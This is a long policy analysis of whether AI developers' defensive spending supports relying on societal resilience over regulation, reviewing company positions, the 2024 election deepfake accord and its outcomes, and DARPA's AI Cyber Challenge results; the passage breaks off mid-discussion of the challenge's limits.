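# What AI developers have spent and delivered on defense, and whether it supports the case for resilience over regulation

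## The resilience argument and what would count as evidence for it

AI resilience is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm when attackers have access to dangerous AI capabilities. Companies that build advanced AI argue that governments and industry should invest in it, and so do independent writers such as the policy analyst Helen Toner and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Some people go further and conclude that if society can defend itself well enough, there is little reason to regulate how developers build or release their models. Developers have begun to support defensive work themselves, with grants, engineering help and free use of their models, and those programs can be used to check the argument against experience.

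The debate is about where policy should act. Upstream rules place legal duties on those who build or release AI models, such as requirements for testing, reporting, security or release. Downstream measures act where the harm would occur, and include patched software, outbreak detection and laws against misuse.

Suppose a new model can find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and one such flaw is in a free, open-source component that many water utilities run. An upstream rule might require the developer to test the model's hacking ability before release and to protect the model from theft. The developer might also choose gated access, which means releasing the model only to vetted users, such as defenders of critical software. Downstream, somebody has to find the flaw before an attacker does and write a patch, a change to the software that removes the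 flaw. The component's maintainer, who is responsible for the project and is often a volunteer, has to approve the patch. Each utility then has to install it to be protected.

For example, a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Upstream rules would require the developer to test whether the model can do this and to show how the developer has reduced the risk. Downstream, DNA synthesis companies can screen the sequences customers order, health agencies can watch for unfamiliar pathogens, and governments can stockpile respirators and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, recommends all of these downstream measures in its *Advanced AI Framework* and notes that they also protect against natural outbreaks.

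Moving the burden downstream can mean regulating other companies instead of AI companies. Anthropic, for example, would require DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water companies, to install patches on a set schedule.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the case for relying on resilience runs as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities will reach attackers whatever rules bind developers (the spread premise).
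2. Defenders can build adequate protection before attackers make heavy use of those capabilities (the timing premise).
3. Someone will pay for that protection, and go on paying (the funding premise).
4. Therefore rules on developers add little.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard stated the spread premise early and forcefully in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). A model is a set of numbers, so anyone who steals a copy can pass it on for free. Howard argued that organizations with about $100 million could train their own models, and that volunteers could defeat limits on computing power by pooling their gaming computers over the internet, unless governments policed personal machines. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, reached a similar view for a different reason. Koonin thinks regulating domestic uses of AI is broadly feasible, but that a verification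 problem at the global frontier makes enforcement there unlike earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses.

Frontier development is nevertheless concentrated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. This is compatible with the spread premise, since many organizations may later obtain an equivalent of a system that only a few could build at first. But it changes what the premise can support. If rules can lengthen the interval between the first dangerous model and its wide availability, they give defenders more time, and the timing premise depends on that interval.

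On timing, Howard argued that if benchtop DNA printers turned out to be dangerous, securing all of them would be a big job, but a much smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. He also expected advanced AI to help identify which infrastructure needs hardening. It may well do so, but building the defenses is often the slower step. Anthropic warns that surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis".

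The funding premise gets less attention than the other two, although the people most exposed are often the least able to pay. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the developer OpenAI, Wojciech Zaremba argues that large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems with AI, while organizations with fewer resources will struggle to deploy the same defenses in time. A small utility or a volunteer maintainer will not start paying for security just because the threat has grown.

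Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if upstream rules do nothing useful besides slowing the spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute this, arguing that a chief task of frontier regulation, perhaps the chief task for now, is to reduce uncertainty about what the risks are and how large they are. A health agency or a software maintainer can use a developer's test results to decide what to prepare for, so a duty to report them has value even if every capability eventually spreads.

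People often conflate two claims about resilience. The replacement claim is that resilience makes upstream rules unnecessary. The complement claim is that society needs resilience alongside upstream rules or developers' own safeguards. Someone can accept the spread premise and make only the complement claim, as Anthropic does for cyberattacks. It expects the relevant abilities to spread "well beyond the handful of developers" that its proposed rules would cover, but it still wants those rules.

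### Regulating uses instead of models

The replacement claim draws much of its support from an older idea about technology law, that the state should punish harmful uses and leave toolmakers alone. Matt Perault makes this case on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He observes that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. Lawmakers did not burden the internet's basic protocols, and they have no special legal regime for making hammers. Perault argues that because fraud, discrimination and unfair trade practices are already illegal with or without AI, governments should train prosecutors and enforce existing laws. He thinks duties on developers would mostly hurt startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance.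 He described rules on model development as "a tax on math" in an interview for Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025).

Bronwyn Howell (2024), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* that a carmaker held legally responsible for every later use of its cars, including a bombing, would keep contractual control of each vehicle or stop selling cars. Howell expects similar liability to push AI developers away from open-source release, since they cannot supervise what strangers build with their work.

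Howard takes the principle furthest. He reasons that a model does no harm until someone uses it, so developing one cannot itself be harmful. This argument covers training, but it leaves open what the law should do about a developer who publishes a model knowing that it gives practical help with a pathogen. His answer on publication rests on a different worry, that keeping full models inside a few companies would give those companies dangerous power over everyone else. He does favor some regulation of how models are used, with mandatory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and safety checks and audits for certain kinds of connection.

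How well this approach works depends on the harm. Perault's examples are mostly consumer harms, such as fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent, where a court can identify an offender and award damages to the victim. Liability does little against an attacker who is anonymous, abroad or indifferent to punishment, and damages can't undo a pandemic. Those cases require other downstream measures, which somebody has to build in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules on use are often more burdensome than rules on models, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting AI. They prefer to regulate the large frontier companies themselves, whatever models they build.

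Andreessen Horowitz itself has since proposed some upstream policy in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The roadmap puts punishing harmful uses first, but it also suggests that a federal office test models for national-security capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and that developers of the more powerful base models disclose basic facts such as intended uses and the period their training data covers. These proposals fall well short of safety duties, but they show that the firm is not arguing purely for replacing regulation with resilience. It justifies relaxed rules on cyber risk by saying that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk", because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. But attackers can still have the advantage when both sides have equal tools, because they need only one utility that has not installed a patch.

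### Where the companies stand

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called an AI resilience ecosystem "essential" under either of two views of AI. In the first, AI is a "normal technology", so society has time to adapt and conventional policy will work. OpenAI put systems about as capable as those of the time in this category, and it asked that most developers, open-source models and almost all deployments face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". In the second, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives at unprecedented speed. OpenAI expected typical regulation to achieve little in that case and foresaw close work with the governments of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

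OpenAI did not base its request for light rules on its praise of resilience, though the two together can look like the replacement claim. Its reason for light rules was that current AI resembled earlier technologies, and it never argued that good defenses would make up for missing duties on frontier developers. Its model for resilience was cybersecurity, including encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency teams, a field that took decades and a great deal of money to build. Zaremba's historical analogies favor the complement claim. He credits the safety of electricity partly to independent product testing and the National Electrical Code, and the control of fire partly to building codes. These are obligations and checks on people who make and install things, so they look more like upstream rules than substitutes for them.

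By June 2026 OpenAI was explicitly presenting resilience as a complement to regulation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) asks Congress for enforceable duties on frontier developers: risk evaluations, yearly independent audits, incident reports, security for unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers. It also proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the center has the staff and expertise. OpenAI then argues for resilience on the grounds that such institutions are "necessary, but they are not sufficient". The company's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), released a day later, pairs the same federal framework with a resilience plan.

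Anthropic also presents resilience as a complement to regulation, but it proposes stronger rules for developers than OpenAI does. Its framework has one part on developers' obligations and another on societal resilience, whose biological measures it calls "the societal complement". The main difference between the two companies' proposals is whether anyone could stop a developer from releasing a model. OpenAI's federal evaluator would recommend changes and leave the decision to the developer, while Anthropic wants some way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offers several designs for this, including one that requires an agency to go to court first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* draws this contrast in its commentary on OpenAI's blueprint.

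Google's proposals concentrate on standards for developers and do not present resilience as a replacement for regulation. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Kent Walker (2026), its president of global affairs, proposed an industry-backed organization under federal oversight to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Existing laws would be adapted to cover widely used applications. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) keeps the same division between frontier models and everyday products. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a body modeled on the financial industry's self-regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first voluntarily submit models to it up to 30 days before release, and the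 plan could later become a condition for selling in the market.

Microsoft's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised the Hassabis proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but praise for a rival's plan suggests little more than sympathy with upstream standards.

Meta comes closest to the replacement claim. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026) that safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to harden every system. He wrote that the long-term answer "isn't to withhold capabilities" but to distribute them broadly, and he warned against any policy that delays American releases "even by a month". In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*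 (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. Meta is acting on this view by releasing model weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently. Publishing capable models also helps make the spread premise true.

Yet Zuckerberg does not argue that resilience should fully replace regulation. He calls government policy "necessary", wants developers to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, and has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the criteria for safe release. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, with engineers to help, so that it can harden critical systems early. This is an upstream measure, though cooperative, and by proposing it he concedes that defenders benefit from a head start.

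Zuckerberg's argument is weaker on biology than on software. Giving everyone the same model does not give them a vaccine, so he relies on controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He would also adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerged. But the first example involving a contagious pathogen could itself be a catastrophe, and Anthropic says the relevant defenses take years to build.

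### A test for defensive programs

Determining whether defenses will arrive in time and who will pay for them requires following a program from announcement to effect, in five steps: pledge, disbursement, output, outcome, and share of the need covered. Statements of intent, even sincere ones, cannot settle either question.

A pledge is an announced intention to spend, which may have no timetable and may never be paid in full, while a disbursement is money that has reached the recipient. According to Zaremba's essay, the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead" across two areas, one of which is curing diseases, and more than $1 billion over the next year across several programs. For AI resilience itself, it was working to finalize more than $130 million in grants. Only this last figure refers to particular grants for resilience, and even that money had not necessarily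 reached anyone.

Some support comes as model credits, which give free use of a company's AI models but can't cover a maintainer's living expenses. Companies usually value credits at list price rather than at their own cost, so a dollar of credits may cost the company much less than a dollar.

An output is what a program produces, such as a bug report. An outcome is the change in protection, such as an installed fix. The last step divides the outcome by the size of the problem. The example below is a hypothetical program to protect the software of small water utilities, two years after launch.

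| Step | Result in the invented program |
|---|---|
| Pledge | $100 million over five years: $40 million in cash and $60 million in model credits |
| Disbursement | $10 million in cash, plus credits with a list price of $15 million |
| Output | 5,000 bug reports; maintainers confirm 2,000 flaws and accept patches for 800 |
| Outcome | Half of the affected utilities install each patch, equivalent to closing 400 flaws everywhere |
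| Share of the need | 400 of an estimated 20,000 serious flaws, or 2% |

The last correction is for additionality, the part of a program's effect that would not have happened without it. If maintainers would have found and fixed a quarter of these flaws anyway, the program accounts for 300 fixes, or 1.5% of the need. At the same pace, it would reach 750, or 3.75%, by the end of its five years if no new flaws appeared. The company could still truthfully advertise a $100 million commitment and 5,000 reports.

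Some flaws are more dangerous than others, so a program that closed the worst 300 might reduce risk by far more than 1.5%. Nobody can count prevented pandemics, so biosecurity programs have to be judged by more immediate outcomes, such as how quickly a surveillance system detects a new pathogen in an exercise, or how many essential workers have a respirator. A small contribution from developers does not refute the funding premise if governments and infrastructure owners cover the rest, but someone making the replacement claim has to show that they will.

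The two claims also have to meet different standards. The hypothetical program would support the complement claim if closing 300 flaws was worth the cost. To support the replacement claim, defensive programs together would have to meet most of the need, in biology as well as software, before attackers had the capabilities. If a program falls short of that standard, its failure does not show that upstream rules work. Testing requirements and release conditions can also fail, through weak enforcement or models built abroad, and they need their own evidence.

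## The 2024 accord on deceptive AI in elections

On February 16, 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies promised to work together against the use of AI to deceive voters. They included developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and social media platforms such as TikTok and X. The agreement covered only 2024, so it is now possible to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

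### What the companies promised

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) defines "deceptive AI election content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that falsify the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important people in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The definition doesn't cover obvious parody, because it isn't convincing. It also doesn't cover text, which the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, criticized because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The signatories also excluded research models and products meant mainly for businesses.

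The companies made eight commitments. Companies that build models would develop ways to identify AI-generated media and assess how people might misuse the models. Platforms would try to detect deceptive content and "appropriately address" what they found. All the companies would share good practices and tools, tell the public what they were doing, keep consulting outside experts and civil society groups, and support public education.

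The accord was loosely worded. Companies were "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels and "exploring pathways" to share detection tools. The accord did not require any company to remove anything, report on its progress, meet a benchmark or spend a set amount, and it set no penalty for doing nothing. Six more companies had joined by May, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024), and the Munich Security Conference eventually listed 27 signatories.

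### How labels, watermarks and detectors work

Much of the technical work concerned provenance, which is information about where a piece of media came from. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a participating tool generates an image, it writes a record into the file stating which program made the image and whether it used AI. It also adds a cryptographic signature, which lets other software check whether anyone has altered the record. When someone uploads the file, a participating platform reads the record and shows a label. LinkedIn, for example, displays a "Cr" icon that people can click to see the image's history.

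The record is stored in the image file but is not part of the picture itself, so a screenshot does not copy it. Re-encoding, in which software compresses a file and saves a new copy, also drops the record unless the software is designed to keep it. Websites and messaging apps often re-encode what people upload, so the record can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. The signature can reveal tampering only if the record is still there. The Brennan Center called C2PA's marking "trivially easy to remove". Two years later, OpenAI still warned users of its image-checking tool that such signals can be stripped out (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*).

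A watermark puts the signal in the content itself. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. The pattern can survive a screenshot or mild compression because it is in the pixels, but heavier compression, resizing or editing can weaken it until the detector misses it. Experts told CyberScoop in 2024 that watermarking was still immature and easy to bypass.

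Detection classifiers don't depend on the cooperation of whoever made the fake. Developers train a model on many real and AI-generated files to detect the statistical traces that generators leave, and the model then estimates the probability that a new file is AI-generated. Someone has to choose the score at which to flag a file, and a lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Re-encoding a file blurs the traces, and a new generator may leave different ones. Some signatories' classifiers were also narrow. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, built one that checks only whether a recording came from its own tools, and OpenAI built its image classifier for its own DALL·E 3. Adobe told Senator Mark Warner, who was following up on the accord, that it did not think detection tools were accurate enough yet and would focus on provenance.

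Labels and watermarks also work only if the company that makes the generator cooperates. Midjourney, whose image generator is widely used, never signed the accord. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it privately and remove the watermarking step, which is partly why the Brennan Center found the commitments from Meta and Stability AI unconvincing. An unlabeled picture may therefore be a genuine photograph, a fake that has lost its label, or a fake from a tool that never adds one. Sen. Mark Warner asked platforms to build or buy detectors for media without credentials, and sent the request to Midjourney and other companies outside the accord (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026).

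Labels would not have helped in the best-known American case of 2024. In January, a robocall in a cloned version of President Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. No social media platform handled the call, and a telephone has nowhere to show a label. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) reports that researchers believed the caller had used ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs, which signed the accord in February, reported blocking clones of major political figures. Such blocking works however a recording is later distributed, but only for voices made with ElevenLabs' own tools.

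### The Brennan Center's assessment

A year after the announcement, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed all 27 signatories. The companies had been given three chances to report. Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates covering the period to September, and the Brennan Center asked each company in December for anything further.

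About 85% of the 27 companies answered Warner, 14 posted an update on the website and 12 replied to the Brennan Center. (The center said less than half posted updates, but its rating sheets include updates from 14.) ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Many reports were incomplete. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three opportunities to report, and 75% in their letters to Warner.

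The center rated each report against each commitment as met, partially met, or not met, with the last category including cases where the company gave no information. It marked a commitment as not applicable where it made no sense for the company's products, such as content rules at the chip designer Arm. It then kept each company's best rating from the three reports. The Brennan Center (2025) published the ratings company by company, and adding them up gives these totals:

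| Commitment | Met | Partially met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to identify or authenticate media | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detect deceptive content on platforms | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Address the content detected | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Share practices and tools within the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
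| Be transparent with the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Consult civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Support public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **75** | **59** | **62** | **20** |

Companies met 38% of the commitments that applied to them. Only Google and OpenAI met all eight. Microsoft, Meta, TikTok and ElevenLabs each met six, Amazon five, Anthropic four and X one. NetApp, a data storage company, and Zefr, an advertising technology company, met none and filed no reports, although Warner's office had never contacted Zefr.

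These ratings reflect how companies reported their work more than how well they protected elections. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, counted before the center combined the three reports, came from companies that had submitted nothing. Some of them may have done useful work without describing it. The high scores are no more reliable, because the center accepted companies' statements in good faith and did not check them against outside evidence. OpenAI did not mention assessing its models for election risks in its first two reports. The center rated it "met" on that commitment because of its third report, which described general safety testing and outside evaluations.

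The center's main complaint was that the accord gave outsiders no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. It had no agreed metrics and no role for independent auditors, so companies chose what to disclose. The center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts. The 2024 result was not unusual for voluntary pledges. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave companies an average score of 52% on promises they made in 2023.

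### What the accord added

In May 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for education about AI. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), Microsoft said that grants had already gone to an AARP program that teaches older adults to use technology, the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, the Partnership on AI, and C2PA, an industry body to which both donors belong. The update doesn't give the amount of each grant. According to the accord's preamble, more than four billion people would be choosing leaders that year, so the fund came to about a twentieth of a cent per person.

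Google told Warner of €25 million in spending on media literacy, and Truepic, which makes authentication software, reported more than $500,000 in grants to 12 organizations. It is unclear how much of this money depended on the accord.

Microsoft reported the most figures on its output. By September it had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people involved in politics. Its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", a rate below 1%. These figures don't measure whether anyone became better at recognizing fakes.

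Much of the work would probably have happened without the accord. Bond reported at the launch that it mostly described efforts already under way. The week before, Meta had announced its plan to label AI images from other companies' tools, and the Brennan Center pointed out that half the signatories had made similar promises to the White House in 2023.

Several changes followed the signing. GitHub banned projects designed to produce disinformation in April 2024, TikTok began reading C2PA records in May, and OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee the same month. This timing does not prove that the accord caused any of them. Stability AI drew the most direct link when it told Warner that, since signing, it had begun intercepting high-risk prompts before its assistant could produce political disinformation. Meta loosened one practice in September, when it moved the label for content only edited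 with AI from the post into a menu.

The companies' best argument for acting together was that fakes spread between services. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Bond that AI content "moves across the internet at great speed from one platform to the next". A provenance label is of little use if only the company that made it can read it, so a joint agreement could have sped up adoption of a common standard even if it contained few new ideas. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’* that the accord would not completely solve the problem but would make a difference.

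When critics asked in May 2024 for evidence of progress, Google's David Vorhaus told CyberScoop that the company welcomed outside scrutiny. Microsoft's Dave Leichtman was confident that the companies would meet their commitments and hoped that the Brennan Center would agree after the election. The center praised some companies for detailed reports but concluded that voluntary commitments could not substitute for enforceable rules.

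### The 2024 elections

AI disrupted the 2024 elections less than some people had feared. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election. Warner, who had pressed the companies hardest, wrote in 2026 that the fake Biden call and a Russian campaign against a vice-presidential candidate had "largely failed" to affect the result.

There was still plenty of misuse. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) lists deepfake videos of politicians endorsing their opponents, hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites, and Russia and Iran using AI to try to interfere in the American election. The most serious case was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election over evidence of Russian interference and cited extensive use of AI. The ruling doesn't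 establish how many votes AI changed, but an annulled election is a large harm.

The accord did not cover chatbots, which also gave unreliable answers about voting. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), experts rated five leading models' answers to questions about voting and judged 40% harmful, 39% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, but one in five of its answers was inaccurate.

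Other explanations for the limited damage fit as well as the accord does. American campaigns had barely begun to use the technology. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Most people also couldn't use the best video generators. CyberScoop reported in May that OpenAI had restricted its Sora model to testers, that the company's chief executive did not expect a release before the election, and that Google was offering its Veo model only to selected creators. The accord did not require these restrictions, which may have prevented more deception than labels did. Some harm may also have gone unseen, since researchers can't easily study phone calls and private messages.

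To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many people tried to make or spread deceptive content and how many of them the companies stopped. The Brennan Center had asked for monthly figures on removals and blocked users in 2024, but the signatories never agreed to provide them. The available numbers were of limited use. TikTok told the center that of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity policies in the third quarter of 2024, it had found over 97% before any user reported them. That percentage excludes videos TikTok failed to remove, and the policies cover much more than AI.

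### From the accord to the 2026 midterms

The commitments ran only "through 2024", and the signatories do not appear to have renewed them. In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference helped organize a roundtable of 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the accord and its future, but the conference's account mentions no new agreement. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (June 2026), two dozen civil society organizations asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the same measures and said that several platforms had scaled back their election programs over the previous year and a half.

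Individual companies kept some of the protections. Bernard found in June 2026 that OpenAI was adding C2PA records and Google's SynthID watermark to generated media. Two competitors therefore shared a watermarking system, as the Brennan Center had hoped in 2024. OpenAI had also decided not to accept political ads, and YouTube offered politicians a tool for finding videos that imitated them. Meta described its labeling rules but no election safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft appeared to have published no update for the midterms, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, had no clear election policy.

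By 2026, campaigns had lost their earlier caution about using AI. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI, 48% of which carried a disclaimer. By early September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending on them. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending by October 11, and over 70% of the videos had no disclosure. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the final figure at more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

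These sums are what sponsors paid to promote the ads, not to make them. They are also undercounts, since the researchers could include only the ads they recognized. One of their methods was to search for AI disclaimers, which made labeled ads easier to find than unlabeled ones, so the true share without disclosure was probably above 70%.

Most of this spending is weak evidence of the deception that the accord addressed, because the researchers counted any use of AI. A campaign that generates a picture of a handshake instead of buying stock footage doesn't mislead voters about a candidate. Mockery is harder to classify. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who was running for the Senate, posted a video that used AI to show his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Viewers could probably tell that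 the dance was a joke, and under the accord platforms were to take care to protect satire and political expression. A later Paxton ad, which Rogelberg described, came closer to the accord's definition because it attributed invented words to a real candidate. It used AI to show his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, taking a crayon to a Bible, which suggests satire, but also giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Talarico accused the campaign of lying.

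State laws use a different test from the accord's. More than 30 states regulated AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and the most common rule requires a disclaimer. Oregon investigated Jonathan Lockwood, a losing candidate in a Republican congressional primary, over whether he had failed to disclose the use of AI in his videos, OPB (2026) reported. Whether an ad complies with a disclosure law depends on its label rather than on whether it deceives anyone, so a convincing fake can be legal. But Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that misinformation may influence voters even when they recognize that an ad uses AI.

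Political ads should be a relatively easy case for people who want to regulate how AI is used instead of how it is developed. The sponsor is often a known campaign that a state can investigate and fine, unlike an anonymous hacker or a foreign intelligence service. But regulating uses still requires a rule, and in 2026 the federal government and many states did not require campaigns to label AI in their ads. Much of the undisclosed use therefore broke no disclosure law.

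## Industry support for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The election accord gave outsiders almost nothing to measure. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, is much easier to judge because its organizers scored every flaw and fix and published the results. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, a federal health research funder, to test whether AI systems could find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided technical advice and free use of their products.

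Forty-two teams entered. A semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven, and DARPA announced the winners on August 8, 2025, at the hacker conference DEF CON.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, which Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, define as an autonomous agent that discovers and repairs software vulnerabilities without human intervention. The organizers gave each system a project's source code and a set of harnesses, which are small programs that feed input to one part of the software. The system then went through roughly these steps:

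1. It looks for flaws. All seven systems used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Five also had language models read the code and pick out suspicious places.
2. It proves that a flaw exists by producing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. This "proof of vulnerability" separates a real flaw from a plausible guess.
3. A language model traces the cause and writes a patch.
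4. The system rebuilds the software with the patch, tries the crashing input again and runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the model usually gets the error and another attempt.
5. It submits the proof and the patch.

Fuzzing and language models complement each other. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or a correctly compressed file, so the fuzzer can get stuck at the code that rejects malformed input. A language model can work out the format from the source code and write a script that generates valid files. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, credited this combination in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), saying "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go".

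### The final

In the scored round, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 48 challenges. The organizers had made the challenges from 24 real projects, including the network analyzer Wireshark and the download tool curl, and had planted 63 flaws in the code. In 32 challenges the systems checked a recent change to a project, and in the other 16 they searched a project's entire code.

The scoring favored repair, with up to six points for a correct patch and up to two for a proof of vulnerability. Systems could also earn up to one point for judging whether an automated scanner's warning was right, and gain or lose up to seven depending on how well they matched the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw. Most of these awards fell by half as the deadline approached. Teams also lost points for inaccurate submissions. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one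 that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its points on that challenge. Without this penalty, Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, would have finished second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for the final. Andrew Carney, who managed the program, gives the semifinal figures in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

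| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, as first reported | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the total to 63. Many news stories use the original total and say that the teams found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%. The 68% patch rate is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

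No single system matched the combined result. Team Atlanta found 43 flaws and second-placed Trail of Bits, a New York security company, found 28, and these counts appear to include some real flaws as well as planted ones. A rule change may explain part of the improvement since the semifinal. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before getting credit for a patch, while in the final the organizers tested patches against every team's proofs.

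DARPA's best-known cost figure is $152 per task. Carney's slides define a task as any successful proof, patch, warning assessment or bundle of linked submissions, so one repaired flaw could count as several tasks. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the scored round, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single system would cost less, because the seven teams duplicated each other's work. Trail of Bits, one of the teams, spent $39,600 and produced 19 successful patches, or about $2,100 per patch (Trail of Bits, 2025). None of these figures includes salaries or the cost of building the systems.

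### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted flaws were probably easier to find than the flaws that remain in well-tested software. After the contest, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by members of several teams and the organizers, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the challenges without a language model. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so maintainers have had a chance to fix most real flaws that are this easy to find. The organizers deliberately made some flaws easy to find so they could test patching. A few were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting the marked code.

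The challenges also narrowed the search for flaws. When the organizers hid a flaw in a recent change, the change was at most 1,407 lines long. They also did not score five challenges that came without harnesses. Real software often lacks suitable harnesses, though, and the fourth-placed team later had to generate its own.

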